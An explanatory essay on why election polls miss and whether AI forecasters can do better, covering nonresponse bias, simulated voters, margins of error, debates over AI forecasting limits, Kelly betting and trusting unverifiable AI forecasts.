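More intelligent forecasters would probably think of more mechanisms and estimate their effects better, but adding up several uncertain effects still gives an uncertain total. If five independent effects can each be estimated only to within about 1 point, the typical error in their sum is about 2.2 points, which is not much better than the usual error of the polls. Forecasters could do better than that only if someone measured the effects.

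### Collecting what is missing

Morris did measure one of them. When people join its panel, the survey company Verasight records how they voted, so in October he could ask 2,028 panelists again and compare their answers. In Morris's *These 2024 Trump voters no longer admit to voting for him* (2026), about 3% of those who had originally said they voted for Trump now said they had voted for Harris, more than twice the rate of switching in the other direction. Most of these people disapproved of Trump, and nearly all planned to vote for Democrats.

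This clever use of old records replaced a guess with a measurement, though a rough one, because only 22 people had switched from Trump to Harris and 11 from Harris to Trump. If each of the 33 had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The comparison also covers only people who join survey panels, who may be more or less honest about their past votes than everyone else.

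In a well-known private attempt to collect missing data, a French trader known as Théo paid a major polling firm to ask people how they expected their neighbors to vote in the 2024 US presidential election, the Wall Street Journal reported. He made tens of millions of dollars on Polymarket by betting on Trump. He thought some Trump supporters would be reluctant to admit their own preference but would reveal it indirectly. He told the Journal that the results strongly favored Trump but declined to share them, saying his agreement with the pollster barred it.

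Théo's success is weak evidence for the method. Polymarket gave Trump about a 60% chance on the eve of the election, so someone who bet on him with no special information would probably have won too. Théo's explanation is also doubtful, because the polling industry's review of the 2020 polls found little sign that people were hiding their support for Trump.

A better reason neighbor questions could work is that respondents know people who don't answer polls. In the world where a candidate has 52% support among respondents but only 48.2% among all voters, the neighbor question gives 48.2% if respondents' neighbors are typical voters and respondents judge them accurately. This removes the bias without anyone else having to answer the poll. If half of the neighbors resemble the respondents, because people live near others like themselves, the question gives about 50.1% and removes only half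 of the bias.

Academic tests of a similar question are encouraging. *Asking about social circles improves election predictions* (Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) reports that people's answers about how their friends, family and other contacts would vote predicted the American election of 2016 and the French one of 2017 better than their own intentions did. In 2020, researchers at the University of Southern California asked both questions in the same tracking poll. Biden led by about 10 points when people gave their own intentions and by 5 or 6 when they described their social circles, and he won the popular vote by 4.5.

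The American results share a weakness, however, because polls underestimated Trump in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Any question that made him look stronger would have improved the forecast, even if it did so only because his supporters put up more yard signs. The same tendency would have made the polls less accurate in 2026. The French result counts against this explanation, but it is one election. A new type of question has its own bias, and forecasters need elections to learn what it is.

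Collecting data has the most potential of these approaches because only it can add information about the people who are missing. Bailey's randomly assigned incentives are another example, and a forecaster with enough money could combine several such methods. The limits are practical, since some people will refuse every request and others don't yet know whether they will vote.

Fake respondents have also become harder to detect in online polls that anyone can join, Dimock warns. They include bot farms using AI and people who lie to earn survey payments. They particularly distort results for young and Hispanic adults, whom pollsters already struggle to measure. More capable AI could therefore help forecasters collect data but also make some of it less trustworthy.

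### Simulating the people who don't answer

Language models can answer survey questions in the role of a particular voter, such as a 45-year-old electrician in Ohio who goes to church every week. This seems to offer a way around people's refusal to answer surveys, since simulated people always respond. In *Out of One, Many*, which introduced the idea, Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real survey respondents and found that the model's simulated votes closely matched how those people said they had voted in past presidential elections.

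Matching old elections is much easier than predicting new ones, because a model may have read about the results. In *United in Diversity?*, von der Heyde and colleagues (2024) tried the harder task with that year's European Parliament elections. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the characteristics of individual voters in several countries, asked it how each would vote, and compared the totals with the actual results. The predictions largely failed, and their accuracy differed a lot between countries and languages. They improved when the model also received detailed information about each person's attitudes, but researchers can get that information only by surveying people.

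*Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, a 2025 study by von der Heyde and colleagues, found that GPT-3.5 overestimated support for the Greens and the Left in Germany's 2017 election. Semafor reported that the startup Aaru, which simulates whole electorates with AI agents, had Harris narrowly ahead in 2024.

A larger test in 2025 used *digital twins*, simulated versions of specific people built from their answers to many earlier questions. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies on both the twins and the real people. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but simulations that used only demographic facts were equally accurate. The correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was only about 0.2. The twins did worse on political questions than on social ones, and were more accurate for people with more education and moderate views.

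These tests used models that are now well behind the best, and newer models may imitate people much better. But better imitation would not solve the problem of nonresponse, because a model can only learn how people vote from records of what they have said or done. From a poll, it learns how respondents vote. Asking it to simulate nonrespondents with the same age, education and religion then reproduces the respondents' answers, which is an elaborate form of weighting.

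Suppose a developer trains a model on the respondents in the world where the candidate is losing, then simulates a million voters. Her simulated support is 52%, with a sampling error of only 0.05 points. Her true support is 48.2%, so the estimate is off by 3.8 points, which is about the sampling error of a poll of 173 real voters chosen at random.

Models also learn from news, social media and books, which might contain hints about people who avoid polls. But people who write a lot online are not typical either, and the developer can't check how well their writing represents the rest of the electorate until the votes are counted. Training on past election results would correct for old biases, but those biases may have changed. Simulation can help pollsters test the wording of a question or estimate opinion in small groups, but its predictions of how people will vote are at best what could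 be inferred from its sources.

If pollsters mix simulated answers into published surveys, other forecasters may mistake those answers for independent evidence. Pew lists synthetic AI surveys among the reasons the 2026 midterms were hard to poll.

### Being honest about what nobody knows

A forecaster who can't find or remove a bias can still allow for it by being less confident. Most stated margins of error cover only sampling error. In *All polls are models now*, Morris (2026) argues that pollsters should be clearer about all the other ways a poll can go wrong. One poll of New Hampshire's Democratic Senate primary in September 2026 had Chris Pappas winning by 13 points, and he won by 32.

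Some pollsters have begun to do this. Wave Polling and Research's *August 7–11, 2026 Poll of U.S. Registered Voters* (2026) surveyed 1,591 people and calculated an ordinary margin of error of 2.96 points. The firm had weighted its sample to match another survey's estimate of how many Americans support each party, and that estimate might be wrong. Allowing for this widened the margin to 3.14 points, which is more realistic but still much too small. In the polls that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues studied, typical errors were about twice as large as the stated margins implied, so a realistic margin would be closer to 6 points.

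The table shows how much a forecaster gains by including the shared error. It assumes an average of 25 polls, with a sampling error of about 0.6 points in the margin and a shared error of 3 points that favors each party equally often.

| Lead in the polls | Chance of winning, ignoring shared error | Expected Brier score | Chance of winning, including shared error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
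| 1 point | 95% | 0.34 | 63% | 0.23 |
| 3 points | Almost 100% | 0.16 | 84% | 0.14 |
| 6 points | Almost 100% | 0.025 | 97.5% | 0.024 |

In the closest race, the overconfident forecaster does worse than someone who always says 50%. Accounting for the shared error lowers the expected score by almost a third, and lower scores are better. The gain is small when the lead is large, because both forecasters are nearly certain and usually right.

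Knowing the actual shared error would improve the expected score far more. In the race with a 1-point lead, a forecaster who knew it and faced only the sampling error would have an expected score of about 0.04. The honest forecaster lowers the score from 0.34 to 0.23, and lowering it from there to about 0.04 requires information about this particular election.

Forecasters can also be underconfident. Someone who believed that shared errors were typically 9 points would give the candidate with a 3-point lead only a 63% chance of winning. Their expected score would be 0.18, worse than the overconfident forecaster's 0.16. Choosing the right amount of doubt depends on knowing how large polling errors usually are. Forecasters have good evidence about this, because the size of errors has been fairly stable for decades and across many countries.

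Widening a forecast's range of uncertainty doesn't change its central estimate. If a forecaster had predicted that Democrats would win the House vote by 9 points, give or take 6, the range would have included the actual margin of 14, but the central estimate would still have been 5 points too low. In South Carolina's Senate race, the Democrat won after trailing the Republican by 2.6 points in the polling average. A forecaster who allowed for a 3-point shared error would have given the Democrat about a 20% chance, which was sensible on the evidence available.

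## Does this limit how far advanced AI can out-know people?

A far more intelligent forecaster with the same evidence might not have done much better in South Carolina. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict more generally that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

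Their reason is that such events have a high irreducible error and that people are already close to the limit. Their prediction applies to trained forecasters, and they are most confident about teams, especially teams with simple automated tools. They admit that people have minor weaknesses, such as poor calibration, and that it isn't clear how much to allow for these.

The prediction has no deadline and doesn't say how large a "meaningful" advantage would be. Ren and Khoja (2025) made a checkable version in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, giving a 60% chance that by the end of November 2026, AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans working without AI. That date has passed, and whether the forecast came true depends on the comparison. In Wilson's summer results, the best bot outscored six of the ten professionals, but it was the best of 274 bots and so probably had some luck.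 There was no measurable gap between teams, which matter most to Narayanan and Kapoor.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a different limit in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Irreducible error can't explain this, because human researchers write papers that reviewers accept.

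Forecasting falls between the two kinds of task, because outcomes eventually show whether most forecasts were right, but not always soon. If AI improves fastest where it can check its work, it should forecast stock prices better than people long before it does the same for elections, even if both are equally predictable.

### A test with a deadline

Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but he hasn't found a decisive refutation of this prediction. He proposes treating it as a test. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then stops improving, there may be something special about the human level, and AI may not soon become superhuman at persuasion or research either. If it keeps improving, people should worry that it will also pass the human level in other skills. Writing in July 2026, he expected to have a good idea of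 the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

His later post, Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, gives a rough scale on which the average person scores 0, the best AI systems about 30 and professional forecasters about 35. AI had been gaining about 0.9 points a month. If that continued, the best systems would reach about 41 by July 2027 and 52 by July 2028. If they instead levelled off with professional forecasters, they would stop near 35, a large enough difference that it should be easy to see.

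But the next US presidential election is in November 2028, four months after the second deadline. The test could show who forecasts better on Metaculus's mix of questions without showing much about American elections. A plateau would also be ambiguous, since AI systems and people could both stop improving because they lack the same information.

### From elections to forecasting in general

Even if people are near the limit of how accurately elections can be forecast, they may not be near it on other subjects. To extend the claim to all forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor would need to show that most questions people care about are as close to chance as elections are.

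In 2010 Daniel Reeves and his co-authors compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film revenues. The markets' typical errors were only about 3% smaller than the models' for sports and 6% smaller for films. Reeves, who writes AGI Friday, concludes that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather, and that a simple rule gets a forecaster nearly as far as anyone can go.

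Alexander replies that sports are a misleading example because leagues deliberately keep them unpredictable. Salary caps and player drafts make teams more equal, since few people would watch a contest with an obvious winner. In Reeves's sports data, the markets' Brier score was about 0.04 better than the score from always guessing 50%. On Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, the professionals beat a similar baseline by about 0.13.

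This is a good reason not to apply a forecasting limit from sports to geopolitics. But it doesn't show that anyone could forecast better than the best humans, because it only measures how much better people do than guessing.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, uses protein structures to argue that people can mistake the limits of their own ability for limits on what can be predicted. Accuracy at predicting these structures had stalled at about 40%, and an observer might have concluded that the remaining error was irreducible. The AI system AlphaFold then reached about 90%. But proteins obey fixed physical laws, and AlphaFold could learn from a large collection of known structures, so the problem is more like forecasting the weather than predicting who will turn out to vote.

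According to the same reply, results were already falsifying the forecasting prediction, because AI was catching up with superforecasters. AI has since caught up, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows for a tie, and only a clear AI lead would refute it.

Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best humans. To estimate by how much, he uses the size of earlier advances as a guide and asks what probability the best possible AI would assign to an event that will happen but that a market puts at 50%.

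| If AI's gain over the best humans matched the gain from | Highest score | AI's average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| Ordinary professionals to Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team | 65 | 56% |
| Human to computer chess | 85 | 62% |

These are guesses, as he admits, and the chess comparison is the weakest. Chess players can see the whole board, so computers beat people by calculating better. That doesn't show how much a better calculator could learn about voters from the same polls.

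Still, even the lowest estimate is a larger advantage than it looks. Suppose half of such events happen, and a well-calibrated AI says 64% on half of the questions and 36% on the others. Its average forecast for the events that happen is

0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36% ≈ 54%

This AI would pick the right side 64% of the time on questions that the market treats as coin flips, but its expected Brier score would be 0.23, compared with the market's 0.25. A small improvement in the score can therefore reflect a very useful amount of knowledge.

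### Do advantages shrink over long horizons?

Even a large advantage in short-term forecasting might disappear over longer horizons. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that better information processing brings diminishing returns as the horizon grows. A sophisticated forecaster can predict the near future much better than a simple rule can, but everyone's errors grow further ahead until nobody can beat the rule.

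Suppose a politician's approval rating keeps 90% of its distance from its long-run average each month, and random shocks also move it up or down. One forecaster knows today's rating exactly, and another knows only the long-run average. The first forecaster's typical error is 56% smaller one month ahead, 15% smaller six months ahead and only 4% smaller a year ahead.

Barak and Edelman conclude that AI will be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. They also think AI should be compared with humans who use AI, rather than with unaided humans as is usual. They doubt that a company run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers.

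Barak and Edelman draw their evidence from Swedish army tests of cognitive skill. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above. The executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scores.

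This is fairly weak evidence about advanced AI. Boards also choose executives for their experience, connections and ability to persuade people, and the data cover only the human range of ability. Forecasting tournaments suggest that skill can improve forecasts further ahead than the approval-rating example implies. In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters were still much more accurate than ordinary volunteers a year before questions closed.

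A company can also carry out a long plan without an accurate long-range forecast, because it can make a decision, see what happens and change course. Slightly better decisions every week could give it a large lead after ten years, even if nobody could have predicted where it would end up.

Barak and Edelman would presumably answer that a human executive with AI advisers can make the same weekly decisions. That depends on whether people can judge the advice. Barak and Edelman point out that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. This is true of a proof or a piece of software, but much less true of an election forecast, which people can't fully check until the votes are counted.

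Chess suggests that people can overestimate what they add to an AI's judgment. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the former world champion Garry Kasparov argued until at least 2017 that a person working with a computer could beat the best computer alone, although the human partner had become useless around 2013. Chess programs can play millions of games, enough to show whose judgment is better, but a campaign manager who overrules an AI's advice in a presidential race may never learn who was right.

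### From forecasting to what AI can achieve

In his test, Alexander assumes that a limit on AI's forecasting would be a sign of limits on its other abilities. Reeves accepts that forecasting has a limit, at least for the next couple of years, but doesn't think this implies limits elsewhere. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. AI will never be better than people at Candy Land, but that isn't evidence about what else it can do. He expects AI eventually to become wildly superhuman at most things, but not at forecasting.

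Events in 2026 support Reeves on this point. AI solved two of the most famous problems in mathematics during the same few months that it was roughly level with the best human forecasters. A mathematical proof doesn't depend on chance or on unknown facts such as who will win an election.

Narayanan and Kapoor can infer a limit on achievement from a limit on forecasting only if they show that the achievement depends on predicting things nobody can predict. That dependence is plausible for a scheme that relies on how millions of people will react years from now, but implausible for designing a computer chip, where engineers can test each version and fix what doesn't work.

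Kapoor and colleagues have another reason to expect slow change, which doesn't depend on forecasting. Even if AI quickly finds promising drugs, clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Institutions can delay the effects of AI however much it knows, although they can also be reformed, as Kapoor and colleagues want.

### What is a small advantage worth?

The value of a small advantage depends on how often someone can use it. The *Kelly criterion*, a rule for making money grow as fast as possible over many bets, illustrates this. At even odds, a bettor following the rule stakes a fraction of their money equal to their chance of winning minus their chance of losing, so someone who is right 53% of the time stakes 53% − 47% = 6%.

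Each win then multiplies the bettor's money by 1.06 and each loss by 0.94. In 1,000 bets they can expect about 530 wins and 470 losses, which multiplies their money by

1.06⁵³⁰ × 0.94⁴⁷⁰ ≈ 6

The typical result is a sixfold gain, but the bettor has about an 18% chance of losing money overall.

If the same person makes one bet per presidential election, their money typically grows by 0.18% every four years, or about 5% in a century. Reaching the sixfold gain would take 4,000 years.

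Bettors also need to know how good they are. If this bettor wrongly believed they were right 56% of the time, they would stake 12% of their money, and their typical growth would fall to about zero. The difference between 53% and 56% reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,100 bets. Someone who bets only on elections therefore can't profit much from a small advantage or find out how large it is.

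A forecaster with a modest edge can make a very large return by betting often. Preseen's AI reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, multiplying its money by about 57,000. At even odds, a bettor who was right 53% of the time could typically do this in about 6,100 Kelly bets, or 200 a week. One who was right 60% of the time would need about 540 bets in total. Alexander says that AI can bet on hundreds of markets every week, whereas a person may need several hours to find one mispriced market and several more to analyze it.

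Alexander asked Preseen's founder whether he could do it again, which by Alexander's rounding would have given him $200 billion. The founder said he couldn't, because Kalshi had a limited amount of easy money, his AI had already taken it, and people with similar AIs were beginning to compete for the rest.

Small markets are a large part of the problem. A bettor with $2 million and a 53% chance of winning each bet would stake $120,000 per bet under the Kelly criterion, but Alexander says a trader can usually put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. If the limit is $5,000, another 1,000 bets would earn about $300,000 on average, a 15% return, compared with a sixfold gain in unlimited markets.

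The story is the founder's own account. Even if it is accurate, profits from small, neglected markets aren't good evidence that an AI can detect a polling error that everyone else has missed.

### Whom should people trust when nobody can check?

Many of the forecasts people most want are about things that won't happen for years, if at all. Alexander asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It estimated a 7% chance, citing 212 sources, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's AI estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said between 5% and 10%.

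The three forecasts agree well, but they could share an error, and nobody can check them for more than a decade. Until then, people have to judge the AI by its record on other questions.

Alexander found it difficult to accept AI forecasts when he disliked the answer. He asked how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centers are doing. FutureSearch's AI estimated 1% and Preseen's estimated 2.2%. People in the AI safety movement, to which Alexander belongs, had put a great deal of money and energy into such a treaty. He decided that AI forecasters were probably not good at this kind of question, but admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time they seriously challenged his views.

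There is a good case that he should have given the forecasts more weight. AI forecasters have done well on a wide range of geopolitical questions, and a treaty is a geopolitical event. He doubted the forecasts mainly because AI experts had beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. But most of that record is about technical progress, and Nardo found that people who predict technical progress well don't predict politics as well. So it isn't clear that the experts' record is a reason to doubt forecasts about an AI treaty.

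However, a good forecasting record can fail to carry over to new questions without warning, as happened when superforecasters underestimated AI progress. That mistake could also affect the treaty forecast, because governments may become much more willing to restrict AI if it advances faster than forecasters expect. Nobody has signed a treaty like this before, so there are also no close precedents to learn from.

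Neither side justifies fully trusting or fully rejecting the AI forecasts. Suppose Alexander had thought there was a 10% chance of a treaty and a 50% chance that the AI forecasters' skill carried over to this question. If he would accept their average of 1.6% if it carried over and keep his own 10% if it didn't, his estimate should fall to about 6%.

The outcome won't do much to settle who was right. If there is no treaty, someone who said 1% gave that result a 99% chance, and someone who said 10% gave it a 90% chance, so the evidence favors the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.1. Reaching a factor of 20 would take more than 30 independent questions of this kind, all with the answer "no".

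Researchers could ask AI forecasters about many other unlikely agreements, such as ceasefires, arms control deals and trade pacts. If about 1 or 2% of the agreements to which an AI gave a 1 or 2% chance were reached, its treaty forecast would deserve more trust. This would still not test the AI on treaties about AI, but it would be a closer test than forecasting interest rates or football.

Working for the treaty may also be a good use of money even if the treaty is unlikely. That depends on how much the work raises the chance of success, which is a question about cause and effect. A campaign that raises the chance from 1% to 2% may be worth far more than one for a treaty that would have happened anyway. Alexander reports that at least one company tries to make causal forecasts by combining many conditional ones, but there are no studies of how well this works.

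If donors take a 1% forecast to mean that the campaign isn't worth funding and stop giving, they make the forecast more likely to come true. Harford notes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and he isn't entirely reassured by very accurate forecasts coming from systems that the world's most powerful companies control. A forecaster that discouraged donors from supporting a treaty would look accurate afterwards, and nobody could tell how much of its success came from foresight.

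An AI's explanation gives people something else to judge, though Harford warns that both language models and human experts are good at making their views sound plausible. Readers can check whether the facts in an explanation are true and whether it omits an important one, but they can't easily check how much weight each fact deserves, since people normally learn that from the outcomes of similar cases. The obstacles an AI lists may still be more useful than its 1% forecast to the people working on the treaty, because they can investigate each one and try to remove it.
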